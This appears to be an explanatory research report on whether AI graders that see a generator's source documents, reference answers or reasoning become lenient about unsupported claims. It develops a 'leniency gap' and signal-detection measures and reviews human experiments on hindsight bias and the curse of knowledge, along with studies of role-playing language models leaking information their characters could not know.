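# Do AI graders that share a generator's context overrate how well its claims are supported?

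## What does it mean for a grader to share the writer's context?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text and then writes text. LLMs now write far more than people can check, so developers often use a second model, called an AI grader, to check their output. The grader receives a piece of text with some instructions and returns a score, a pass or fail verdict, or a written critique. Research papers mostly call this "LLM-as-a-judge". This report calls the model that wrote the text the generator, though one model can be both generator and grader.

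Graders often receive more than the text they grade, such as the documents the generator worked from, a correct answer for comparison, or the reasoning that led to the text. The reader usually has none of this. Experiments show that people who know something tend to overestimate what others know or can follow, which is called the curse of knowledge. An AI grader might make the same mistake and pass a claim whose support is missing from the page, because it can supply that support itself.

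### Where graders work and what they receive

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines a grader as a function of the sample it judges and an "evaluation context". The same model with the same instructions is effectively a different grader with a source document than without one.

The most familiar use of graders is evaluation before release. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code can check whether a program runs or a number matches, while models can grade tasks that have many acceptable answers. In one of the guide's examples, a customer-service agent handles a refund, and the grader must check, among other things, that the agent's reply is based on the results of a policy lookup. The grader can only do that if it is given those results.

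Graders also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a generator produces many answers, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For mathematics and code, a simple program can often compute the score. For essays, summaries and advice, developers increasingly use a grader with a rubric (a list of criteria). Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, report growing use of model-written rubrics. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a generator on rewards from a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A grader's blind spot does more harm in training than in evaluation, because if the grader doesn't penalise missing support, its rewards won't teach the generator to provide it.

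Graders are also used in deployed systems. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring after deployment, alongside development, as a main use of graders, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions code review, content moderation and compliance review.

Whoever builds a check largely determines what its grader sees. In the usual arrangements described in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a general-purpose grader sees the answer and the prompt that produced it, and sometimes a list of criteria or a correct answer. Graders that check summaries or search-based answers also see the source passages. Standard templates have no slot for the system prompt, the policy or the tools. In training, graders often see only the response, according to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). The default grader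 in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software sees the question, a grading criterion and the answer, but a developer can add the whole chat history with a single setting, according to *Model Grading*, part of the software's manual. If the developer doesn't name a grader, the software uses the model under evaluation to grade its own answers.

### What there is to share

The discussion from here on uses an invented example in which a language model summarises a hospital's annual report. The summary includes the sentence "The discharge programme cut readmissions", with no figures or citation. The annual report does contain the evidence, a trial with 1,000 patients. Half went through the programme, and 12% of them were back in hospital within thirty days, compared with 18% of the other half.

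The annual report is the source document. A grader that reads it alongside the summary has information about the trial, which the summary's reader lacks.

A reference solution is a correct answer or worked solution prepared in advance. Here it might be an expert's summary of the same report with the percentages in it. The generator never had this summary, so it isn't shared in the way the annual report is, but it creates the same problem because the grader can see the missing figures. A marking scheme lists what earns and loses points. For image questions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, gives the grader a human-written list of facts, some marked essential, and has it check whether the response covers them.

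A grader may also share the generator's reasoning or conversation. The generator's working notes might include "Trial section, 12% against 18%, so the programme works", which gives the justification that the summary lacks. But the notes may also contain only an assurance, such as "I checked the readmissions claim against the report." Chen and colleagues study accounts of this second kind, which they call procedural traces, and stress that a trace need not be a faithful log of anything the model did. So a grader that reads the generator's reasoning may get the evidence or only an assurance, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

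The last source of information is the knowledge stored in the grader's own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A grader that has absorbed hundreds of articles about discharge programmes may find the hospital's claim plausible on that basis alone. No protocol can remove this knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues call a second channel, partial and unreliable. Instructions don't fully suppress it either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told models to forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes, and about half of the advantage from knowing remained. The knowledge can even override material on the page, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* when they gave graders reference answers that contradicted it.

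A context-rich grader sees the text together with shared context or a reference answer, while a context-stripped grader sees the text alone or with only what the text's reader would have. The stripped grader still has whatever it learned in training, so it can't stand in for an uninformed reader. If the hospital's annual report was in its training data, for example, it may already know about the trial. A comparison of the two conditions therefore measures only the effect of adding context to that knowledge. It can't detect leniency that comes from the weights, because that leniency is present in both conditions and cancels out.

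### Three questions about one sentence

The claim that the programme cut readmissions raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether it is grounded (meaning that the source material supports it), and whether the summary itself gives its reader that support. People often confuse these questions, and much of the literature on grading uses words that make them easy to confuse.

Earlier work has distinguished the first two, at least in part. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the facts, but notes that some researchers treat the source as the fact, which removes the distinction. Cheng and colleagues test for the two separately. The sentence in the summary could be grounded but false if the hospital botched its trial, or true but ungrounded if the programme works but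 the annual report never mentions it.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test groundedness by asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s", where s is the statement and P is some part of a source. For example, the claim that a discharge programme cut readmissions passes if the hearer would affirm "According to the annual report, the discharge programme cut readmissions". They do not judge whether s is true, which they leave to separate checks on the quality of the source.

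Their full definition also requires the system to provide P along with s. The bare hospital sentence fails that condition, even though it easily passes the "according to" test. In their summarisation task, however, the article being summarised serves as P, and the annotators can see it. They don't judge whether a reader with only the summary could find the support.

Finer classifications of support mostly describe how a sentence relates to a document, not what the text offers its reader. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, separates sentences that a document supports explicitly, sentences it supports by implication, and sentences that also need outside knowledge.

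*WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering in companies, has its grader break an answer into claims and search the retrieved passages for evidence on each. The score is the number of supported claims, plus half the number of partly supported ones, divided by the total. According to the grader's instructions, this measures grounding in the evidence, not correctness. The grader also records which passage supports each claim. The hospital sentence would therefore get full marks, and the grader would supply the citation the summary lacks, but only in its own output, which the reader of the summary never sees. This is correct behaviour for a prompt about grounding, but it would be a mistake to take the score as evidence that the summary justifies its claims.

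Criteria that sound closer to the third question can conflict with it. Xu and colleagues have graders compare two responses on faithfulness first, then completeness, then conciseness. Completeness means covering the essential information, which might or might not include evidence. For part of the conciseness test, they created the worse response by adding direct quotations from the source to a good one. This is reasonable if the user wanted a short answer, but it means visible evidence counts as padding.

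Here is how the hospital sentence fares with a careful grader in each condition.

| Question | Grader with the annual report | Grader without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | Probably, if the trial was sound | Plausible, from general knowledge |
| Is the claim grounded in the source? | Yes, the trial supports it | Cannot tell |
| Does the summary state its justification? | No, it gives no figures or citation | No, it gives no figures or citation |

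The grader needs the source to answer the middle question, so sharing context isn't simply bad practice. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A grader given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The answer reads like a careful refusal to guess. When the grader was also given the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price range per square foot. Even a more capable grader would have missed the error without the passages, because the information it needed wasn't in its input.

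In the bottom row, by contrast, the summary contains everything needed for the answer, so the two columns should agree. If a grader answers "no" without the annual report and "yes" with it, the report has caused an error.

The source can also help a grader detect that something is missing. A grader that has read about the trial can tell that the summary left out the percentages. If the trial had covered only patients over seventy, the grader could also tell that the summary had dropped this important restriction. Shared context could therefore make a grader more lenient by filling gaps in the summary, or stricter by exposing them, and experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

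### The hypothesis and the leniency gap

An omission is a step, premise or piece of evidence that a claim needs and the text leaves out. (What a claim "needs" depends on the reader. A cardiologist and a patient want different things from a hospital summary, and nobody needs a citation for the boiling point of water.) The hypothesis is that a grader asked whether a text justifies its claims will pass more texts with omissions when it sees the generator's context than when it doesn't. The leniency gap measures this:

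leniency gap = P(pass | omission, context shown) − P(pass | omission, context withheld)

The leniency gap is the share of texts with an omission that the grader passes with the context, minus the share it passes without. The hypothesis predicts a positive gap. Other researchers use "leniency" differently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), for example, uses it for the average amount by which a grader's total exceeds the correct total. The leniency gap instead compares the same grader's pass rates with and without the context.

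The measured gap is meaningful only if the grader, the text and the instructions stay the same while the context changes. Kumar and colleagues do this with prompts that are byte-identical except for the block that holds the source. The experimenter must also know which texts have omissions, ideally from having made them, and must instruct the grader to answer the third question. A grader that is asked "does the source support this?" and passes the hospital sentence has made no mistake, so a gap measured under that instruction doesn't test the hypothesis.

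### Why the gap is not enough

Suppose a researcher collects 200 summaries like the hospital's. In 100 of them a claim lacks support that it needs, and the other 100 are complete. With the source documents, a grader flags 30 of the texts with omissions and 5 of the complete ones. Without the documents, the same grader flags 60 and 40. (These counts are invented too.)

The grader passes 70% of the texts with omissions when it has the context and 40% when it doesn't, a leniency gap of 30 points. But the context raises the pass rate of complete texts by even more, 35 points. Without the context, the grader catches more omissions because it complains more about everything. It raises 40 false alarms, which are complaints about claims that the text adequately supports, compared with 5 when it has the context.

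A fairer overall score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of faulty items the grader flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5. The grader scores (0.30 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.625 with context and (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60 without it. The grader without context is stricter but no more accurate.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because it depends on how common omissions are. If only 10 in every 100 texts had one, the context-rich grader would be right 88.5% of the time and the stripped grader 60%, but a grader that passed every text unread would be right 90% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the balanced measure for this reason. It also shows that doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives the fraction of a true difference between generators that appears in the grader's results. That fraction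 is 0.25 for the context-rich grader and 0.20 for the stripped grader. If one generator left out needed support in 10% of its texts and another in 30%, the context-rich grader would report 7.5% and 12.5%, and the stripped grader 42% and 46%. The real difference of 20 percentage points would shrink to 5 with the context-rich grader and 4 with the stripped grader.

A grader can therefore pass more omissions for two quite different reasons. It may have become more lenient, wanting stronger grounds before it complains about any text. Or it may have become worse at telling texts with omissions from complete ones. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the study of how people pick out faint signals, gives each its own number, and Chen and colleagues apply it to AI graders. Imagine that the grader forms some degree of suspicion about every text and flags those above a threshold.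 Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the faulty and the sound texts lie on that scale of suspicion. The criterion, written c, is where the threshold sits. If H is the share of faulty texts flagged and F the share of sound texts flagged, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher c means a grader slower to complain.

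The table below keeps the leniency gap at 30 points and varies only how many complete texts the grader flags when it has the context.

| Condition | Omissions flagged | Complete texts flagged | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context withheld | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Context shown, original counts | 30 | 5 | 0.625 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Context shown, only the threshold moves | 30 | 15 | 0.575 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
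| Context shown, discrimination weakens | 30 | 25 | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

In the original counts the context made the grader more lenient and also better at telling the texts apart. With 15 false alarms it would have become more lenient and nothing else. With 25 it would be close to guessing, and this is the pattern to expect from a grader that can no longer see the difference between what it knows and what the text gives. The leniency gap is identical in all three. (Balanced accuracy dips in the threshold-only row because it is highest, for a given d′, when the threshold sits midway. And d′ rests on an assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which real graders may not respect. It is safest to look at both error rates.)

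Published evaluations sometimes report whether graders err towards leniency or harshness. *OSReward* (2026), which tests graders of computer-use tasks, plots the two kinds of error separately because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one a grader makes more often. Graders don't always err towards leniency. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, more elaborate traces made some graders reject sound work more often without making them worse at detecting errors.

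A grader that can't tell faulty texts from complete ones needs to be replaced or given a different view of the text, but if only its threshold is misplaced, moving the threshold is enough. Where to put it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With equal numbers of faulty and complete texts, and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the context-rich grader in the original example does slightly better, making 75 mistakes in 200 texts against the stripped grader's 80. The stripped grader does better once a missed omission is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

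## What do experiments on people show about judging with knowledge others lack?

The worry about AI graders draws on fifty years of experiments on people. In most of them, one group receives some information, another group doesn't, and the experimenter asks the informed group to judge as someone without it would. If people could set their knowledge aside, the two groups would give the same answers on average. Their answers usually differ, but the size of the difference varies a lot between tasks, and one of the best-known effects shrank by more than half when other researchers repeated the experiment.

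### Knowing how things turned out

The founding experiments on hindsight bias appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. It gave some reason to expect either side to win, since the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought well in their own mountains, where the British suffered from heat and cold. The students then gave a probability to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Some students read only the passage. The others were in four groups, and each group read an added sentence that gave a different one of the four outcomes as the real one, so three groups read a false ending.

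Students who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, and students who had read that the British won gave them 57%. A false ending had a similar effect. Students who had read no ending gave the Gurkhas a 21% chance, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them 38%. Across six versions of the experiment, reading an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points.

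This may not be a mistake, because someone who learns how a war ended has learned something about wars of that kind and may reasonably decide that the result was likelier than it looked. Fischhoff acknowledges this, and his other two experiments avoid the problem by asking about judgments made without knowing the ending. In one, students read an ending and then tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, they guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had read the passage with no ending.

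| What the informed students estimated | Comparisons in which the reported ending gained | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 |
| What they would have answered without the ending | 13 of 16 | 9.2 |
| What other students answered without the ending | 14 of 16 | 8.7 |

The instruction to disregard the ending removed less than a fifth of the effect, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The bottom row is closest to grading, because a grader deciding whether a summary gives its reader enough support must also estimate how things look to someone who knows less.

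Fischhoff also had students rate how relevant each statement in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. The statement that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses was rated 4.3 by students given no ending, 4.1 by those who had read of a Gurkha victory, and 5.8 by those who had read of a British victory. The same statement seemed like stronger evidence to students who had read the ending it pointed to. When students guessed how students given no ending had rated the statements, their guesses also depended on which ending they themselves had read.

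In two versions of the first experiment, students also reported how much they had relied on the passage and on outside knowledge. Those who knew the ending said they relied less on the passage. In the third experiment, students who knew the ending gave more reasons for their answers than students who were not told the ending. Fischhoff suggests that knowing the result may help people know where to look for reasons and what to accept as a reason. A grader that did this with the hospital summary from the earlier example might read a vague phrase such as "after careful evaluation" as a reference to the trial.

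### Knowing the answer and guessing what others will say

The name "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Economists often assume that a well-informed seller can work out what a less-informed buyer will think. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989) tested that assumption. Fifty-one business students predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from an analyst's report and a record of past earnings. Other students then received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and guessed the first group's average prediction. Their guesses were checked against the real average, and they earned money for those within 10% of it.

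The informed students' guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. The researchers described the lean with a simple model:

guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (uninformed group's prediction)

Here w is the strength of the curse of knowledge. At w = 0, people set their knowledge aside completely, and at w = 1 they assume that everyone else has it too. If the uninformed group predicted $3.00 per share and the company earned $4.00, an informed person who guessed that the group had predicted $3.50 would have w = 0.5. Average bias was positive among students who guessed individually, even though they were paid for accuracy.

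In this model, judgments shift towards what the judge knows, which doesn't always make them more lenient. A grader whose source supports a claim would overestimate how well a reader can see the support. A grader whose source contradicts a claim would overestimate how easily a reader can see the error, and might mark down a text for a flaw that nobody could find by reading it. The leniency gap should therefore be positive when a text omits support that the source provides, but the model gives no reason to expect a positive gap when the source undermines the claim.

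One of the reports shows how this could happen in a text. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals and energy company, earned $3.37 per share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The analyst wrote that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. Camerer and colleagues point out that a student who knows the 1980 figure can see that the 30 cents accounts for the rise, and may assume that any careful reader would have added it back. The 30 cents stands out less to a reader who doesn't have the 1980 figure. The report leaves out the step from the acquisition to a forecast of about $3.67. The informed reader fills it in and may not notice doing so. A grader that passed a text with a missing step would be doing nearly the same thing.

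### Knowing what the words were supposed to convey

In some experiments, the extra knowledge is what a speaker or writer meant. In *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, a Stanford doctoral dissertation, Newton (1990) asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs, according to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, an article on legal writing. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocking. But tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, so we should not expect errors this large when people judge ordinary prose.

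In a later experiment by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, speakers saw a picture, such as a man running after a woman who is cycling, and tried to convey it with an ambiguous sentence, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle." According to *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on an online forum, speakers believed listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. The essay also reports that when listeners had misunderstood, speakers thought they had understood 46% of the time, and when listeners had understood, speakers thought they had misunderstood 12% of the time.

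If a misunderstanding counts as a fault to detect, the speakers caught 54% of the faults and raised false alarms in 12% of the cases where they were understood, for a balanced accuracy of 0.71. They could tell to some extent when they had failed, but they tended to assume they had been understood. People who overheard the speakers expected listeners to understand 56% of the time, slightly less often than the listeners actually did. The speakers' overestimate therefore seems to come from having produced the sentence rather than from how it sounded. This is a reason to be careful about letting a generator grade its own text.

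Readers can also know a writer's intention without having written anything. *Language users as problem solvers* (Keysar, 1998) describes a story in which June recommends a restaurant to her colleague Mark, who takes his parents there. He then tells her, "You wanted to know about the restaurant, well, marvelous, just marvelous." In one version the dinner was poor, and in the other Mark enjoyed it, but June doesn't know which. Participants judged whether June would take the remark as sarcastic. Since she hears the same words either way, their answers should not have depended on the dinner. *Illusion of Transparency* reports that in the original 1994 study, 59% of participants who had read about the bad dinner thought June would perceive sarcasm, compared with 3% of those who had read about the good one.

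The result was the same when Mark left a written note, so participants weren't just imagining a sarcastic tone of voice. Keysar also tested a version where Mark hated the restaurant but wanted to spare June's feelings. Participants knew the dinner was bad, but they expected June to hear sarcasm no more often than when the dinner was good. Keysar concludes that participants hadn't simply lost track of who knew what, but that once they understood what Mark intended, his words seemed to express it plainly.

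In *Illusory transparency revisited*, Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000) replicated the effect with the original stories, but questioned whether it shows an illusion of transparency. Readers may simply be puzzled by characters who behave uncooperatively, such as a man who leaves a sarcastic message for someone who can't know it is sarcastic. In a follow-up, *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?*, they attributed the results to demand characteristics, meaning cues that lead participants to guess what the experimenter wants. Keysar (2000) defended his interpretation in *The Illusory Transparency of Intention*.

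A comment below the forum essay raises a different objection, that people who know each other, as Mark and June do, usually manage to communicate. Mark's intention is therefore some evidence of what June will understand, and it is reasonable to use it. The sarcasm experiments can't rule this out because June is fictional, so there is no fact about what she understood. The experiments with earnings forecasts, tapped songs and ambiguous sentences are stronger evidence of a real mistake, because they compare people's estimates with what uninformed people actually said or understood. Graders' judgments could similarly be compared with the answers of real readers who have seen only the text.

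### How large is the effect?

The most thoroughly checked result comes from an adult version of the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether young children understand that other people can be wrong about something the child knows. Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, made this version sensitive enough to detect errors in adults. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves it to another container, then rearranges the containers so a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look in each container first.

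Participants who knew that the violin was now in the red container gave that container 34% on average, while those who knew only that Denise had moved it gave the red container 23%. This 11-point difference is an effect size of d = 0.47 (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers). Knowing that Denise had moved the violin to a purple container that stood somewhere else had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that people project their knowledge only if they can find a plausible reason for the other person to act on it. Here the reason was that the red container stood in the violin's old place.

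Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the puzzle seven more times with larger groups. Their combined estimate for the effect of knowledge was d = 0.20, less than half the original. In the largest experiment, with 917 people, those who knew the violin was in the red container rated that container at 22%, while those who didn't know where the violin was rated it at 17%. In two of the experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also rated the red one higher than people who didn't know where the violin was. Knowledge of the violin's location can't explain that difference, so the puzzle may not purely measure projection.

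In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) then found a larger effect in three experiments with about 1,300 people (d = 0.31, or 0.39 when they calculated it as the earlier studies had). They had expected people to project less onto someone unlike themselves, so some participants read about a foreign character or a dog. Overall, the bias was not significantly smaller for either. People seem to project their knowledge even onto someone who obviously doesn't share it, so telling a grader that the reader is very different from it may not help much.

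The hindsight experiments have a mixed record too. FORRT's database of replications lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 paper, two of which failed (the entry is *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*). The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people answer as if they hadn't known the ending. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. The database also lists a student's failed replication of the violin puzzle (the entry is *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*), but it leaves out the ten experiments described above. A count of successes and failures is less informative than the estimates of effect size, because a small study will often miss a small but real effect. By the standard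 formula, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, whereas Birch and Bloom had about 50.

These effect sizes can be converted into a leniency gap. In the previous section's invented example, a grader without the context passed 40% of the texts with omissions. Suppose that its suspicion scores for those texts follow a bell curve, and that showing it the context lowers the scores by d while the threshold for flagging a text stays the same.

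| Size of the shift | Omissions passed with context | Leniency gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.20 (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt) | 48% | 8 |
| d = 0.31 (Farrar and Ostojić) | 52% | 12 |
| d = 0.47 (Birch and Bloom) | 59% | 19 |

The invented gap of 30 points would need a shift of about 0.78, well above all three. An effect found with a puzzle about a violin may not carry over to documents, for people or for machines. But if graders were about as biased as people are in this task, the effect would be easy to miss in a test with a few dozen texts but large enough to matter for a system that grades millions.

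### From judging events to judging work

Knowing the result also seems to distort judgments of someone's work, including grading. Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by how it turned out. Camerer and colleagues expect people who oversee others to judge good decisions as bad when they end badly, and bad decisions as good when they end well. They also cite research finding that public discussions of medical cases make doctors think the diseases were easier to diagnose than they were. Gross and Bayen (2017) raise a similar concern about juries, who know that harm occurred and may overestimate what the defendant knew beforehand. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper in a patient safety journal applies the idea to people who investigate medical errors. It quotes a warning that such reviewers tend to simplify the problem the practitioner faced, because knowing the outcome makes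 the correct choice look clear.

An investigator who knows that a patient died is likely to find the error more obvious than it was, and so is a grader whose context shows that a claim is false. A grader whose context shows that a claim is true is more like a manager reviewing a reckless decision that turned out well. In both cases, the reasoning looks better than it was because the conclusion was right.

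None of these experiments had people mark a text for missing support, so the parallel with graders is limited. Participants estimated matters of degree, such as how likely an outcome was or how many listeners would understand. They didn't have to say whether a particular sentence was on the page, and there is little reason to think they would have got that wrong. A grader can check whether the hospital summary contains a percentage by looking, but to decide whether the summary gives a reader enough reason to believe that the programme worked, it must imagine how the summary reads to someone else, and people make mistakes when they try to do that. If graders resemble people, context should do more harm when the instruction is "is this claim adequately justified?" than when it is "list the evidence given for this claim".

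### Why it happens, and which explanations predict missed omissions

One explanation is that people start from their own view and then correct it, but not enough. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) found evidence for this in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. Participants took longer to say that someone else would see a thing differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. Their errors grew when they were hurried and shrank when they were rewarded for accuracy. Keysar likewise found a much larger effect in the sarcasm stories when participants had to answer as fast as they could.

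The same pattern appears when people interpret a remark addressed to them. Suppose a friend of John's daughter arrives at his house and asks, "Is she ready?" The friend must mean the daughter, because she doesn't know, as John does, that his wife is also getting ready to go out. In an experiment modelled on this situation, people were slower to identify the right person and made more mistakes when they privately knew of a second candidate. They knew enough to rule her out, but they considered her anyway and then had to correct themselves.

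This explanation predicts that graders will miss omissions. A grader would first read the text with everything it knows, find that the claim holds up, and only then ask whether the text itself shows why. If it rushes the second step or doesn't finish it, it will overlook what the text leaves out. The explanation also predicts that more effort would help graders notice omissions.

Fischhoff preferred a different explanation, that people absorb new information into everything else they know about the event as soon as they receive it. This changes how they read the passage about the Gurkhas, perhaps without their noticing, and they have no separate, uninformed reading to return to. He also suggested that someone who knows the ending may reason backwards from it, as a person solving a maze from the exit misses the wrong turns open to someone starting at the entrance. This explanation also predicts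 that graders will miss omissions, especially where a text hints at its evidence without stating it, as the Diamond Shamrock report did, because a bare claim gives them less to reinterpret. More effort should help less than under the first explanation, because the grader's knowledge has already altered its reading of the text.

People may also judge by fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind, and mistake their own ease for clarity in the text. An experiment with forgotten idioms by Keysar and Bridget Bly fits this idea, although they didn't design it to test fluency. They taught some participants that "the goose hangs high" means the future looks promising, its original meaning, and taught others that it means the future looks gloomy. Both groups thought the meaning they had learned made more sense and that someone who had never heard the phrase would be more likely to guess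 it. According to Keysar, the more participants had used the idiom, the less sense the opposite meaning made to them. A grader that judged this way would miss omissions most often on topics it has the most information about, even if that information came only from training.

Other explanations concern memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people were asked to recall their answers, and for events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. People who can't recall an earlier judgment have to reconstruct it, and what they have learned since affects the reconstruction. Gross and Bayen report that this biased reconstruction contributes more to hindsight bias than damage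 to the original memory does. Hindsight bias may even be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes research in which people misremembered their estimates after learning the true values of other items in the same domain, and also got better at estimating values for new items.

A grader that sees the text and the source together from the start has no earlier judgment to recall, so memory can't explain much about its verdict. Memory could matter when a grader first reads the text alone, then sees the source and can revise its verdict. Recording the first verdict before showing the source would avoid the problem.

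### What reduces the bias

Instructions to ignore the knowledge did very little in the 1975 experiments. Epley and colleagues found that rewards reduce the bias, while Camerer and colleagues say that they don't. But everyone who made estimates in Camerer and colleagues' earnings experiment could earn money for accuracy, so there was no unpaid group to compare with. The experiment shows that the bias persists when people are paid, but not whether payment reduces it. The two results are compatible if rewards reduce the bias without removing it.

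Camerer and colleagues gave some students feedback after each guess by telling them the uninformed group's true average. These students were no less biased than those who got no feedback. With 13 students in one group and 19 in the other, only a large improvement would have been detectable.

Trading worked better in two further experiments, where nine students at a time traded assets whose value equalled the uninformed group's prediction. Anyone who overestimated what that group knew stood to lose money. After trading, the bias in their estimates was about half that of students working alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The researchers think the less biased traders had some idea that they were less biased and traded slightly more often, so the others could learn from them. A simple vote among several graders doesn't work like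 this, because the most biased grader's vote counts as much as any other. Graders who have all seen the same source may also share a bias, which averaging won't remove.

A common suggestion for reducing bias is to make people think about alternatives. Keysar illustrates this with an exercise for readers, not an experiment. Native speakers of English find it obvious that "to go against the wind" means to do something the hard way, but the opposite meaning seems a little less absurd once they consider that a headwind helps a plane take off and a kite fly. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for reducing bias have been effective in various areas. A grader could similarly list what else a reader might take a sentence to mean, or why a reader might doubt it, before deciding whether the text has answered the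 doubt.

Withholding the information was the most complete remedy in these experiments. Camerer and colleagues asked 31 students who had not seen the 1980 earnings to guess what the uninformed group had predicted, and their guesses showed no consistent bias in either direction. These students could estimate what an uninformed reader would think, but without the actual earnings they could not check whether that reader would be right.

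## Can language models set aside what they have been shown?

The hypothesis about graders assumes that language models let information they have been shown affect what they say or decide for someone who lacks it. The effect is largest in role-play, where many models fail badly, though most of the strongest rarely fail. When models estimate probabilities, as people did in the hindsight experiments, the effect is small and can go in the opposite direction.

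### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

Games and simulations often use a language model to write a character's dialogue. The software keeps a record of the scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character knows, and passes the whole record to the model. The model therefore has information that its character lacks. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models hold that information back.

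In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't understand Spanish. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The character shouldn't know, but Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, had the character mention a mirror in the warehouse.

A model could also name the warehouse by luck. To allow for guessing, Zhang wrote each of 480 scenes in two versions, or twins, which differ only in the hidden fact (an object and a place). Each reply then gets a score:

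net use = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own version, and I(foil) is 1 if it names the one from the twin. Each is otherwise 0. Guesses cancel out on average, because a guess that is right in one version is wrong in the other. If 75% of replies named their own scene's fact and 5% named the twin's, net use would be 70 percentage points.

Zhang tested 11 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points when the speech was in a language missing from the character's list of known languages, and 72 points when it was in English but the record marked it as inaudible to the character.

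Most of the models read the scenes correctly. In separate calls, Zhang asked each one, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes, and in the scenes they got right, net use was 68 points, no lower than in the full set. One reply contained both the correct reading and the leak: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." For unheard speech, two models often misread the record, which explains some of their leaks.

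The leak extended to actions the character couldn't see (61 points) and private messages it couldn't read (72 points). It also affected decisions. When four models chose which of two places their character should search, moving the hidden object from place B to place A made them 49 to 63 points more likely to choose A. This task is closer to grading than dialogue is, because the model makes a choice and doesn't have to repeat the secret.

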